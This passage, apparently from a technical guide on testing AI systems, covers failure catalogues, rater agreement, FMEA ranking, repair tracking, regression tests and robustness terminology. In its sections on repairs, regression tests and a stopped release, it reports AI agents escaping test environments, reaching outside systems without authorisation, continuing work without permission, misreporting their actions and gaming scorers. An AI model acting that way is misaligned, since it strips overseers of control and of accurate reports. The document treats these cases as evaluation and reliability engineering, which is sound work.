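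The detector misses 24 of the 80 people in one group (30%), compared with 1.9% of everyone else. A tester looks through the 80 cut-outs and sees that most show someone crouching beside a pallet. This suggests the failure mode "returns no box for a crouching person".

Small groups can have high miss rates by chance. If the program divides the 2,000 people into 200 groups of ten, and the detector has a 3% chance of missing each person, about seven groups will still have a miss rate of 20% or more. The team should therefore use one set of pictures to find the groups and another to measure their miss rates. It should also check where the pictures came from, because 80 cut-outs from one short video may show the same worker in the same posture.

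A slice also doesn't establish which condition matters. Most of the 80 people are crouching, but they are also next to pallets, and perhaps most of those aisles are dim. To test the effect of posture, the team can photograph the same workers in the same places, first standing and then crouching. If the detector misses far more of them when they crouch, posture matters. If it misses both about equally often, the pallets or the light are more likely to be the cause.

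### Agreement between raters

A catalogue is useful only if different people put the same case under the same entry. To test this, two raters label the same cases without seeing each other's answers. For example, they might each sort the same 100 failures of the refund agent into "wrong payment" and "other".

| | Rater B: wrong payment | Rater B: other |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: wrong payment | 60 | 10 |
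| Rater A: other | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 80 of the 100 cases. But each uses "wrong payment" 70% of the time, so they would often agree even if they assigned labels at random in those proportions. Both would choose "wrong payment" in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and "other" in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, for a chance agreement of 58%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining 42 percentage points they achieved:

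κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

Kappa depends on how common each label is. If both raters had used each label half the time, 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60. If each had used "wrong payment" for 95 of 100 cases and they had agreed on 92 of the 100, kappa would have been only 0.16, because chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement. Testers should therefore publish the table of counts along with kappa.

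The 20 disagreements are often more useful than the score. If most involve an agent that paid the right sum to the wrong customer, the raters may disagree about whether "wrong payment" includes payments to the wrong recipient. The team can then rewrite the definition, but it should measure agreement again on new cases because the raters have already discussed the old ones.

Raters can share a mistake, so high agreement does not make their labels correct. Models used as raters may also disagree with each other. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that model judges given identical inputs and definitions sometimes disagreed about why a run had failed.

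### Published catalogues for agents

Several research groups have published catalogues that testers can adapt. Barke and colleagues developed theirs from 125 failed runs of three agent systems. Their annotators wrote a short description of each failure and merged similar descriptions until new runs revealed no new kinds of failure. They then froze the definitions and applied them to 45 runs from other datasets. The nine categories include misreading a tool's output, inventing information and departing from instructions or a plan.

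Three annotators independently labelled 30 of the runs, and kappa for each pair was between 0.87 and 0.93. The runs came from the three original systems, where no critical failure had "invalid tool call" as its final label. The test therefore gives almost no evidence of whether annotators agree on that category.

MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, covers teams of agents that work together. According to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), its developers identified 14 failure modes from 150 run records with the help of expert annotators, who agreed with a kappa of 0.88. A model then labelled 1,642 records from seven agent frameworks. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes MAST's three groups of failure modes: system design issues, such as breaking the task specification or lacking a rule for when to stop; misalignment between agents,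 such as ignoring another agent's input; and verification problems, such as checking a result badly or not at all.

*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the lead developer of MAST, describes a method that generates a new catalogue for each system. Models read the system's run records, propose failure modes and remove duplicates. Four models then label records that the method held back. The method accepts the catalogue once their average kappa reaches 0.75 on broad areas of failure and the catalogue covers enough of the failures. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that agreement shows that the models apply the catalogue consistently, not that its entries are correct.

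They therefore also compared the models' labels with those of human experts on 117 run records. Kappa was 0.68 with a generated catalogue and 0.52 with the 20 categories that people had written for those records. These figures again measure agreement on broad areas, so they don't show that models and experts would choose the same specific failure mode.

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 695 incidents of failures between agents and people from two public databases and sorted them into 12 modes, which they revised in more than sixteen rounds. They split a mode when its cases differed in what the user could have done. For example, one mode covers users who see a failure but have no time to stop it, and another covers users who try to stop the agent and fail. The largest mode, with 261 incidents, covers agents that did more than the user asked. In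 one incident, a journalist asked an agent to find cheap eggs and it bought a dozen.

| Catalogue | Data | Entries | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barke and colleagues | 170 failed runs | 9 | 0.87 to 0.93 between pairs of people, on 30 runs |
| MAST | 150 run records, later applied to 1,642 | 14 | 0.88 between expert annotators |
| Cemri and colleagues | Run records of the system under test | Varies by system | At least 0.75 between models; 0.68 with experts in one comparison |
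| Wang and colleagues | 695 public incidents | 12 | 0.74 to 0.93 depending on the mode, on 139 incidents |

These kappas can't be used to rank the catalogues, because the cases, labels and raters all differ. The catalogues also describe different aspects of a failure. Barke and colleagues would probably classify the double refund as misreading a tool's output, since the agent took a timeout to mean that no payment had gone through. In MAST it looks like step repetition. Wang and colleagues would be more interested in whether anyone noticed the error before it did harm.

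### Fixed and data-derived catalogues

A tester can adopt a fixed catalogue before seeing any runs or derive one from the system's failures. A fixed catalogue lets the tester start at once and compare different systems, or the same system over time, but some failures may not fit any entry. When Barke and colleagues applied their tool to 1,022 runs from the MAST collection, 7.6% received a label with no counterpart in MAST's catalogue, such as an unreachable tool.

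Other entries may never apply. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Three MAST modes, including loss of the conversation history, do not arise when each agent keeps its own record. The paper also lists several failure modes that MAST does not include.

Cemri and colleagues generated catalogues for six kinds of task and measured how much the catalogues varied. For each pair, they divided the number of shared entries by the number of distinct entries across both catalogues. The average was 0.14, equivalent to two lists of 16 entries with four in common. When they mapped the entries to broad families of failure, the average rose to 0.50. Broad families therefore carry over from one system to another much better than specific entries do.

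The practical advantage of a generated catalogue seems smaller than this difference suggests. Cemri and colleagues had coding agents check their own work against a list of failure modes. On a set of 50 programming problems, one agent solved 25 without a list, 34 with MAST and 35 with a generated catalogue. Over three rounds of 50, another agent solved a total of 96 out of 150 without a list, 101 with MAST and 106 with a generated catalogue. The problems come from SWE-bench Verified, where a difference of a few problems could also be due to faulty tests.

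A label from any catalogue doesn't by itself explain why a run failed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to runs by three models and found incorrect verification in 66% to 94% of failed runs, but also in 14% to 50% of successful ones. In one of Cemri and colleagues' tests, the median failing run had four labels and the median passing run had three. Testers need to label some successful runs too, so that they can tell harmful behaviours from ones that are merely common.

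It makes sense to derive the refund agent's specific entries from the shop's own cases and assign each to a broad group from a published catalogue. The shop can then compare groups after it changes the model, even if the specific entries differ. It also has to keep old definitions, because a failure mode can seem to disappear when somebody merges it with another.

### Estimating completeness

A catalogue covers only the failures that someone has found. To estimate how much is missing, testers can count the modes with exactly one case. Suppose the shop has sorted 200 failures from a random sample of requests, and six of them belong to modes seen only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure belongs to a new mode is

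6 / 200 = 3%

If we remove one of the 200 failures at random, there is a 3% chance that its mode doesn't appear among the other 199, because six of the 200 are the only examples of their modes. The next failure we observe should have about the same chance of showing a new mode if it comes from the same source. This estimate is rough because it rests on only six cases.

It also applies only while the sampling stays the same. If the shop starts selling abroad or changes the model, new modes may appear much more often. Nor does it apply to failures from an adaptive search, because the program keeps returning to conditions that have already produced failures. Thirteen double payments from one fuzzing campaign would make the catalogue look more complete than it is.

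The estimate also depends on how the team groups cases. If it puts every failure under "agent made a mistake", no mode has exactly one case and the estimate is zero. If it gives each failure its own entry, the estimate is 100%. The team therefore has to settle its grouping rules before it calculates the figure. A 3% chance of a new mode does not mean a 3% share of the harm, since the missing mode could be the one that exposes every customer's data.

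Wang and colleagues checked the catalogue's completeness by reading a random 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had passed over. They found 23 relevant incidents, all of which fitted the existing 12 modes. At that rate, their search missed about 228 incidents, or roughly a quarter of all the relevant ones. They concluded that the catalogue was saturated, but 23 is a small sample. Even if 12% of the missed incidents belonged to new modes, there would be about a 5% chance that none of those 23 did. The databases also contain only incidents that became public, so they rarely include failures that a company caught internally or that nobody noticed.

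## Ranking failure modes and checking repairs

A catalogue of failure modes soon has more entries than a team can repair before the next release, so the team has to decide which to repair first and then check whether each repair worked. Figures for the running examples are again illustrative.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers have long ranked failure modes using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). It began in US military procedures of the late 1940s, and Boston and colleagues name aerospace, car making and medical devices among the industries that shaped it.

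Analysts fill in one row of a worksheet for each failure mode. They start with something the system is supposed to do and ask how it could go wrong. For each answer, they record the likely cause, the effect on people or property, how anyone would notice, and which existing control prevents the failure or limits the harm. They can do this before anything has failed, whereas the catalogue is built from observed cases. Testers can then try to trigger the predicted failures, and analysts add a row for any observed failure mode they missed.

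| Function | Failure mode | Suspected cause | Effect | Detection | Existing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return a box for every person within 10 metres | No box for a crouching person in plain view | Few crouching people in the training photographs | Vehicle hits a worker | Release test with pictures of crouching people | Speed limit in narrow aisles |
| Return boxes only for people | Box around a coat on a hook | Few empty coats in the training photographs | Vehicle brakes for nothing and deliveries run late | Complaints from warehouse staff | None |
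| Refund eligible purchases once | Pays again after a timeout hides a completed payment | Tool accepts the same request twice; standing instructions don't cover timeouts | Shop loses the price of the order | Comparison with the payment provider's ledger | $200 cap on each payment |
| Open only the customer's own orders | Opens another customer's order during a search | Search tool returns every order with the same surname | A stranger's address appears in a reply | Rule that checks order numbers in run records | Standing instructions forbid it |

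Filling in the second row shows that the camera's specification has no requirement against false boxes. Until the team adds one, a needless stop counts only as an anomaly. The control in the last row is weak because a model can fail to follow its instructions. A search tool that returned only the customer's own orders would be a much stronger control.

FMEA is poorly suited to analysing combinations of failure modes, since each row covers one mode of one function. Analysts who examined the payment tool and the agent separately could miss the double refund, which depends on both.

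### The risk priority number

Traditional FMEA ranks the rows by a risk priority number. Analysts score severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, and multiply the three scores.

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No box for a crouching person | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |
| Box around a coat | 3 | 5 | 5 | 75 |
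| Second payment after a timeout | 5 | 3 | 4 | 60 |
| Another customer's order opened | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 |

By this ranking, the warehouse team should deal with the coats before it deals with a fault that could kill someone. The shop's ranking happens to look sensible, so a team that tried the method there first might not notice the flaw.

The scores, like the severity classes in the specification, are only ranks, so their product has no clear meaning. If the warehouse team renumbers its severity scale so that a needless stop scores 2 instead of 3, the product for the coats drops to 2 × 5 × 5 = 50 and the crouching worker comes first, even though the order of the consequences and everything in the warehouse are unchanged. The ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers, so it is not a sound basis for deciding what to repair.

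The occurrence scores distort the result too. If a score of 2 means once in 100,000 pictures and a score of 5 means once in 1,000, a failure scored 5 is 100 times as common as one scored 2, but its occurrence score makes the product only 2.5 times as large.

A better release test for crouching people might lower the detection score from 3 to 1, and the product of the scores from 60 to 20, without improving the detector itself. The lower number is justified only if somebody acts when the test fails. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident on 20 September 2026 in which an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot. Monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

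Multiplying the three scores ranks two failure modes reliably only when one scores at least as high as the other on every scale and higher on at least one. That mode then has the higher product however the team numbers the steps on each scale. The ranking is unreliable when one mode is worse in one respect and better in another, which is when a team wants help ranking them.

### Ranking by severity or expected loss

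One alternative is to sort by severity class first and use occurrence only to order modes within a class. The crouching worker then comes before the coats under any numbering that keeps the classes in order. Boston and colleagues routed their findings by a rule of this kind, with four severity levels adapted from a US military safety standard:

- catastrophic: escalate at once and halt automated processing
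- critical: a person reviews the result before anyone relies on it
- marginal: sample periodically
- negligible: handle automatically or defer

They also assess probability and exposure, meaning how much of the system a failure affects and for how long, but severity alone determines whether a person must review the finding. The rule does not rank the 243 findings sent for human review, so a team with that many would still need to estimate which are most frequent.

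A strict severity-first rule can also waste effort. It would rank a fatal accident that requires three independent safeguards to fail in the same second above a damaging error that happens every day. It seems better to require a decision before release on every mode in the top severity class, whether that is a repair, a limit on use or a signed acceptance of the risk, and to rank the remaining modes by expected loss.

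Expected loss is the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity, as in the formula from Pan and colleagues. It avoids the problem with the risk priority number as long as both quantities have real units. Suppose the second payment occurs in 1 of 1,000 requests and costs $40 on average, for an expected loss of $0.04 a request. The shop also estimates that it discloses another customer's data in 1 of 20,000 requests, and that each disclosure costs $2,000 in notification and compensation. That expected loss is $0.10 a request, so the disclosure ranks higher.

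That order is uncertain. One case in a random sample of 1,000 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.003% to 0.56%, so the second payment could cost between a tenth of a cent and 22 cents a request on average. The 13 double payments found by fuzzing cannot narrow this range, because the fuzzer made timeouts far more common than they are in use. For the camera, severity is the harder problem. The team would have to assign a monetary value to a worker's leg injury before comparing it with a late delivery, and most teams would do better to leave injuries to the severity gate.

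### Four levels of failure in AI systems

An analyst experienced with pumps may not know what to write in the "failure mode" column for an AI agent. Pan and colleagues offer a starting point by sorting AI failures into four diagnostic levels. The examples below are from the running cases.

| Level | What goes wrong | Example | Some of the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical component | Model, data pipeline, retrieval or supporting software gives a bad result | Detector misses a crouching worker | Validation; monitoring for changes in inputs |
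| 2. Operational loop | Agent skips a check, retries without limit or stops too late | Agent pays again without checking the first payment | Validators; rollback; handing over to a person |
| 3. Agentic conduct | Agent's actions break rules on authorisation, honesty, privacy or safety | Agent opens another customer's order | Minimal permissions; separate software that approves actions; kill switches |
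| 4. Network and governance | Agents mislead each other, or oversight is weak | A checking agent built on the same model approves a wrong refund | Independent verification; automatic cut-offs |

The second and third levels are easy to confuse. At the second, an analyst examines whether the agent ran its checks and stopped when it should have. At the third, the analyst examines whether its actions stayed within what the owner had authorised. An agent can retry a payment clumsily while using only the tools and orders it is allowed to, or run every check on its list and still open a stranger's order.

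Severe incidents tend to spread across levels. Pan and colleagues find failures at all four levels in the 2026 cybersecurity evaluations where agents reached real systems. An agent discovered a way out of its test environment, continued past the intended boundary and affected systems it had no permission to touch, while the people running the evaluation had too little oversight of it. Assigning such an incident to a single level would hide some of the possible repairs. The levels are most useful as a prompt to look for those repairs. For example, a shop that classifies every double refund as a model error will keep replacing the model, when it might only need a check before the second payment call.

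Pan and colleagues also provide an FMEA table for AI that lists 12 failure modes, with the levels, typical causes, detection signals and controls for each. For unsafe actions, the causes include ambiguous operating procedures and excess permissions, and one signal is an attempted destructive tool call. For tool failures, the signals are a spike in tool errors and unusually long runs. Those signals probably wouldn't reveal the refund agent's problem, because one timeout isn't a spike and one extra payment call barely lengthens the run.

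Some entries are broader than a failure mode as the term is used here. "Distribution drift", for example, means that inputs have changed since training, which is a cause of failure. The camera team would have to turn it into something like "misses people in the new winter uniforms" before writing a test.

The table has no columns for effect, severity or occurrence, so it can help a team list failure modes but not rank them. Pan and colleagues say they give no failure rates because public accounts of AI incidents rarely record exposure, meaning the number of miles, working hours or tool calls over which the failures occurred. Most of the recent agent studies they cite are preprints that use simulated tasks or faults the researchers made up. Without field records so far, Pan and colleagues describe several of their own recommendations for agents as sound practice whose effect on reliability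 hasn't been measured.

Their figures for self-driving cars show how much exposure matters. In the California reports, Waymo had 224 exits from autonomous mode and Zoox had 58, but Waymo had driven far more miles. Its rate was 0.083 per 1,000 miles, against 0.593 for Zoox, so ranking the companies by count would have put them in the wrong order.

### The corrective-action loop

Once a team has chosen a failure mode to repair, it needs to track the repair. Reliability engineers do this with a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS). The team records the failure, diagnoses it, repairs it, retests, and checks for new failures that the repair may have caused. Pan and colleagues count retraining, revised instructions and narrower permissions as repairs, each of which creates a new version of the system that needs its own evidence.

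The catalogue entry serves as the record for order 1182. The agent paid twice in 9 of 30 runs of the smallest case, and the team suspects two causes, so testers change one thing at a time. When they add a paragraph about timeouts to the standing instructions, the agent pays twice in 3 of 30 runs. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten even if the new paragraph had no effect. When they restore the old instructions and make the payment tool refuse a second payment of the same amount on the same order, the agent pays twice in none of 30 runs.

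If the failure rate were still 30%, the chance of 30 clean runs would be about 1 in 44,000, so the second repair clearly had an effect. But from these runs alone, the testers could not rule out a remaining rate of up to about 10%, and they would need 299 clean runs to bring that limit down to 1%. Unlike the new paragraph in the instructions, this repair is a few lines of ordinary code, so the testers can check it by reading it, which is better evidence than a few hundred runs.

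The search for new failures then finds a case in which a customer returns two identical $40 lamps from one order. The agent refunds the first, but the repaired tool blocks the second refund as a duplicate. The repair has replaced a $40 loss, which is a minor failure in the shop's specification, with the refusal of an eligible customer, which is a serious one.

A better version gives each intended refund its own identifier and blocks any second payment under that identifier. It refunds both lamps, and a retry after a timeout does not pay twice. This works only if the software around the agent assigns the identifier. If the agent created a new one for each retry, the double payment would return.

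The same loop applies to systems that change themselves. Pan and colleagues want every update that such a system keeps to go through the loop as a repair, with independent tests before and after and a person's approval for consequential changes. Otherwise, an update could raise a task score by exploiting the scorer, and the owners might mistake this for an improvement.

### Regression tests and version records

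The payment tool's repair affected one rule, but retraining a model can change its behaviour on any input, including inputs it used to handle well. Regression tests are repeated to check whether a change has broken something that worked before.

Suppose the camera team adds photographs of crouching people, retrains the detector and runs both versions on the same 700 labelled people.

| Condition | People | Missed by old version | Missed by new version |
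|---|---|---|---|
| Crouching | 100 | 30 | 4 |
| Upright, bright aisle | 500 | 5 | 6 |
| Upright, far end of a dim aisle | 100 | 8 | 15 |
| Total | 700 | 43 | 25 |

The overall miss rate falls from 6.1% to 3.6%, but misses in dim aisles nearly double. A team that looked only at the total would release the new version without noticing this increase. Because both versions were tested on the same pictures, the team can compare them person by person. In dim aisles, the new version misses 10 people whom the old one found and finds 3 whom the old one missed. If the two versions were equally good there, a split at least this uneven would occur about 9% of the time. This doesn't prove a regression, but a miss could injure someone, so the team should collect more pictures from dim aisles before it decides.

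Agents need a different rule for passing, because they sometimes fail by chance. Suppose the shop has 200 regression cases and the agent handles each correctly 99% of the time. If a single failure blocked a release, the shop would block about 87% of harmless updates. Instead, it could run each critical case many times and investigate any failure. For minor cases, it could compare the failure rate with the previous version's.

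The regression set should contain the smallest case for every failure mode in the catalogue, including those that the team has repaired, as well as a sample of ordinary requests that the system handled correctly. OpenAI uses regression tests to check its models against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to disregard its safety limits.)

Testers can also turn an incident into a repeatable test. OpenAI built one after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to its *GPT-6 Astra*. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and measures how often the model goes beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without production safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%.

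Such a test covers the failure that inspired it better than it covers related failures. Mint reports that AISI found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on a simulated software supply chain. The two tests ranked the same models in opposite orders. Both results could be right, since the tasks differed, but a developer who ran only the first test would have had no evidence of the second problem.

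None of these comparisons means much unless the team knows which versions it compared. The record of each repair should therefore contain:

- the catalogue entry and the requirement it broke
- the cause, and the test that confirmed it
- the version before and after, including the model, instructions, tools and settings
- the versions of the test cases, the oracle and any judge
- the number of runs and failures before and after
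- every regression case that got worse
- any new failure modes, and who accepted the remaining risk

Test cases and judges need version numbers because they change too. If the team corrects a faulty label between two runs, the detector's score can rise with no change to the detector.

In *Tailorable Risk-Informed AI Test and Evaluation Strategy (TRAITES) Framework*, Lanus, Meno and Freeman (2025) match the test schedule to how often the system changes. A single test before release may be enough for a fixed system, but a system that learns continuously needs monitoring that triggers a test. For systems in between, they warn that testing less often than developers update the system will miss faults. If the shop rewords its agent's instructions every week and tests every fourth week, three versions in four go to customers untested. When a test fails, the shop has four changes to investigate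 instead of one.

### A release stopped by test results

Test findings led OpenAI to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed for complex tasks with less human help. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the company had planned an October launch but said on 28 September 2026 that it had shelved the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done.

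Other outlets relayed these details from the Wall Street Journal. In some tests, the model continued a project without asking permission or did not accurately disclose its actions. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal did not name. Without knowing which evaluations they were, outsiders can't judge how much worse the model did or whether a different test would have shown the difference.

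Mint reports that the model had also become less prone to "model laziness", the tendency to slacken when a task gets difficult, and that OpenAI faced a choice between persistence and staying within safe limits. The two are plausibly connected, since an agent that gives up less easily has more chances to exceed those limits. A single average over both kinds of test could have hidden this trade-off, just as the total hid the dim aisles. OpenAI also said that GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model that reached the public chatbot on 20 September, so that incident should be recorded against another model.

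OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after holding back GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes OpenAI's test results for the new model and a companion, GPT-6.2 Sol. Both performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developers and users intend, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI also found regressions in their resistance to jailbreaks and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse.

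These results compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, the last version OpenAI had released. To find out whether the problems in GPT-6.1 are gone, testers would have to run all three versions on the two evaluations where GPT-6.1 did worse, without changing the evaluations.

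## How robustness, resilience and fragility differ

After retraining, the detector missed 15 of 100 people in dim aisles, up from 8. Whether that makes it less robust, less resilient or more fragile depends on how those terms are defined, and engineers use them in conflicting ways. The figures for the detector and for the invented camera units below are illustrative.

### Two meanings of robustness

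The Department of Defense guidebook notes that some technical communities use "robustness" to mean insensitivity to small changes in input, while others use it to mean acceptable worst-case performance. A detector can have either without the other. If it misses a worker in grey overalls against a grey wall, and still misses him when the light changes slightly, it is insensitive to the change but its worst case is unacceptable. Another detector may noticeably redraw the box around a person whenever a lamp flickers, which makes its output sensitive, but its worst case is acceptable because it never loses the person and the vehicle always slows down.

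The guidebook's glossary uses the second meaning, defining robustness as avoiding unacceptably poor performance regardless of inputs or mission context. ISO/IEC 25059, a quality standard for AI systems, is just as demanding. As quoted by arc42, a website on software quality, it requires a robust system to keep its level of functional correctness "under any circumstances". No finite set of tests can establish that. SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)*, part of an online reference work for systems engineers, includes an older ISO/IEC/IEEE definition of robustness as the degree to which a system functions correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions. This definition suits testers better because they can list such conditions and try them.

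Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by engineers from the aerospace, rail and car industries, keep both meanings. Their "global" robustness is the ability to perform the intended function despite abnormal or unknown inputs. Their "local" robustness means giving equivalent responses to similar inputs. A classifier f is locally robust at an input x, within a distance δ, if

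f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ

Someone has to choose how to measure the distance between inputs, and Delseny and colleagues warn that good similarity measures are very hard to design for data such as images. For example, shifting a picture one pixel sideways can change almost every pixel value, while painting over a distant worker changes only a few.

The formula also leaves out the correct answer, so a detector that always returned an empty list would satisfy it on every picture. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Robustness*, avoid this by separating stability from robustness. They call a classifier stable on an input if no permitted manipulation changes its prediction, and robust only if the prediction is also correct.

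### Where robustness ends and resilience begins

Delseny and colleagues separate robustness from resilience by how far conditions have moved away from normal. They describe four ranges, which fog in the warehouse's cold store can illustrate:

- In clear air, the detector works as expected.
- In light fog, it still finds people because it is robust.
- In dense fog, it misses people, but a fog sensor has already made the vehicle crawl and rely on its laser scanner. The component has failed, but the system has not, because it is resilient.
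- In even denser fog, the scanner fails too, and so does the system.

Delseny and colleagues use robustness for the component and resilience for the system around it, while the Department of Defense guidebook also uses robustness for the system. Both discuss runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches a learned component and switches to a simpler, more dependable alternative when the component appears untrustworthy. Delseny and colleagues treat this as a way to achieve resilience, and the guidebook recommends it for improving system robustness. If a vehicle's learned detector fails and the alternative takes over, someone testing the detector sees a failure followed by a rescue, while someone testing the vehicle sees it keep working. Anyone who describes a system as "robust to dense fog" therefore has to specify what was tested.

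According to the guidebook, testers also have to verify that the monitor recognises in real time when the model is undependable, that the system switches to the backup and back promptly, and that the backup can do the job. Delseny and colleagues add that a backup may fail for the same reason as the component it replaces. They suggest using different training data, model types, sensors or hardware for the two, but admit that it is hard to show how far such differences prevent shared failures.

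### Competing uses of resilience

Delseny and colleagues call a system resilient if it continues to operate after an error or fault, even if it recovers nothing. A draft standard from ISO/IEC (2024) defines resilience as the "ability to provide required capability when faced with adversity", with a note that the capability required under adversity can differ from the usual one. If the warehouse requires only that a vehicle crawl safely in fog, one that does so is fully resilient under this definition, even if it takes an hour to return to normal speed. The finished standard, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering — Systems resilience concepts* (2026), likewise concerns what systems can do under adversity.

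Other definitions of resilience include more than recovery. SEBoK's *System Resilience* lists avoiding, withstanding and recovering from adversity as three broad ways to achieve it. The warehouse could therefore make its operation more resilient by keeping vehicles out of the cold store whenever fog forms, even though the vehicles would perform no better in fog. A version of the article lists robustness beside graceful degradation, which is the ability to move to a desirable state when damaged. This seems to make robustness one part of resilience, whereas Delseny and colleagues place resilience beyond the limits of robustness.

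The broadest definition comes from a US defence project, SERC's *Framework for AI Resilience through Evaluation of Systems and Technology (FAIREST)* (2026), which describes resilience as the ability to "resist, absorb, recover and/or adapt" when adversity threatens critical functions. Because of the "and/or", a system that never falters and one that fails and then recovers can both qualify, so a single resilience score wouldn't show a buyer which kind they were getting. The project avoids some of this vagueness by deriving separate testable requirements, including detecting the degradation, finding its root cause, responding and retesting. In a simulated minefield, a strategy based on the framework encountered fewer mines than the degraded model did. This is evidence that responding was better than continuing with the degraded model, but it doesn't show how much of the original performance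 was recovered.

In *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024) distinguish reliability engineering, which prevents failures before deployment, from resilience engineering, which helps the system recover from failures after deployment. This is a sensible way to organise teams, but teams should still test resilience before release. For example, the shop can make its payment tool time out in a test environment and measure how long the refund agent takes to resume correct service.

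Calzavara and colleagues use "resilience" in a different sense. They study decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, and worry that a robustness score depends on which test inputs were drawn. In their example, the same tree scores 0.7 on one test set and 0.4 on another that is very similar. They call a classifier resilient on an input if it is robust on that input and stable on every neighbouring input that the testers might have drawn instead.

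A decision tree has one question, "is x greater than 10?", and an attacker can move x by up to 0.75. Inputs between 9.25 and 10.75 are unsafe, because the attacker can push them across the boundary. A test input at 11 is safe, since the attacker can lower it only to 10.25. But if the testers could just as easily have drawn any value within 0.5 of 11, they might have drawn 10.6, which the attacker can push to 9.85. The tree is therefore robust at 11 but not resilient. In Calzavara and colleagues' example, resilience is 0.4 on both test sets, so the lucky draw no longer makes the tree look better.

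This definition doesn't involve breakdown, recovery or time, and most engineers would call it a stricter kind of robustness. It still addresses a real problem, and a team that reports robustness from one small test set should check whether a second set gives a similar figure.

### Fragility and brittleness

In everyday speech, a fragile thing breaks easily, which would make fragility another name for low robustness. Pravin, Martino and colleagues (2023), in *Fragility, Robustness and Antifragility in Deep Learning*, use the word roughly this way, for performance that gets worse under stress. Nassim Taleb, a writer on risk, instead calls something fragile if harm accelerates as stress grows, so that doubling the stress more than doubles the damage.

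Suppose one detector misses 2 of 100 people in clear air, 12 in light fog and 22 in medium fog, so each step up in fog adds ten misses. A second detector misses 2, 4 and 20, so the first step adds two misses and the next adds sixteen. The second detector is at least as good in all three conditions and would be more robust by any reasonable measure. It is also more fragile, because its misses increase by more at the second step than at the first, while the first detector's increase evenly.

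The difference matters when conditions vary. In steady light fog, the first detector misses 12 people and the second misses 4. If the air is instead clear half the time and moderately foggy the other half, the first still averages 12, but the second averages 11. A warehouse manager could estimate the first detector's misses from the average amount of fog, but the same method would give far too low an estimate for the second, because most of its misses happen in the foggiest hours.

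A system is brittle when a very small change in its input causes a large change in its output, whether or not the output gets worse. Suppose a tester shifts every picture by one pixel, and a detector misses 6 of 100 people before the shift and a completely different 6 after it. Its miss rate hasn't changed, so by that measure it is robust to the shift. But the result has changed for 12 people, and comparing only the totals would hide this brittle behaviour. The detector that always returns an empty list is never brittle, but it is useless because it never finds anyone.

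### Working definitions

Testers need one definition for each term, and each definition should lead to a different measurement. In the working definitions, robustness is how well performance holds under the stated stressors, resilience is how well it recovers after a loss, and fragility is how much losses accelerate.

Under these definitions, resisting and absorbing stress now count towards robustness, but avoiding stress counts towards neither robustness nor resilience. A warehouse that keeps its vehicles out of fog has narrowed their operating envelope, which should be credited separately. Robustness also covers only the listed stressors, so it excludes the unknown inputs that Delseny and colleagues include.

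"How well performance holds" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to the change in performance under stress or to the level that remains. A detector that misses 50 of 100 people in both clear air and fog has held its performance, while one that misses 2 in clear air and 10 in fog has lost some, even though it misses far fewer people in both conditions. Testers therefore have to report the level of performance under stress as well as the change. Because resilience concerns what happens after a loss of performance, measuring it depends on where the team has set the limit of acceptable performance.

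### Four components compared

The table shows four invented camera units, each with its own detector and automatic contrast setting. The figures are people missed per 100, and the required maximum is 5. The ratings in the last three columns are relative to the other units.

| Unit | Clear air | Light fog | Medium fog | Dense fog | Ten minutes after fog clears | Robustness | Fragility | Resilience |
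|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 8 | High | Low | Low |
| B | 2 | 22 | 42 | 62 | 2 | Low | Low | High |
| C | 2 | 2 | 3 | 13 | 2 | High | High | High |
| D | 2 | 12 | 32 | 82 | 70 | Low | High | Low |

Units A and C both miss an average of 6 people across the three levels of fog, but A misses two more at each step, while C misses almost nobody until the fog is dense. Unit B performs badly in any fog but recovers completely when the air clears. Unit A's performance drops only slightly in fog, but its contrast setting sticks, so it still doesn't meet the requirement after the air has cleared.

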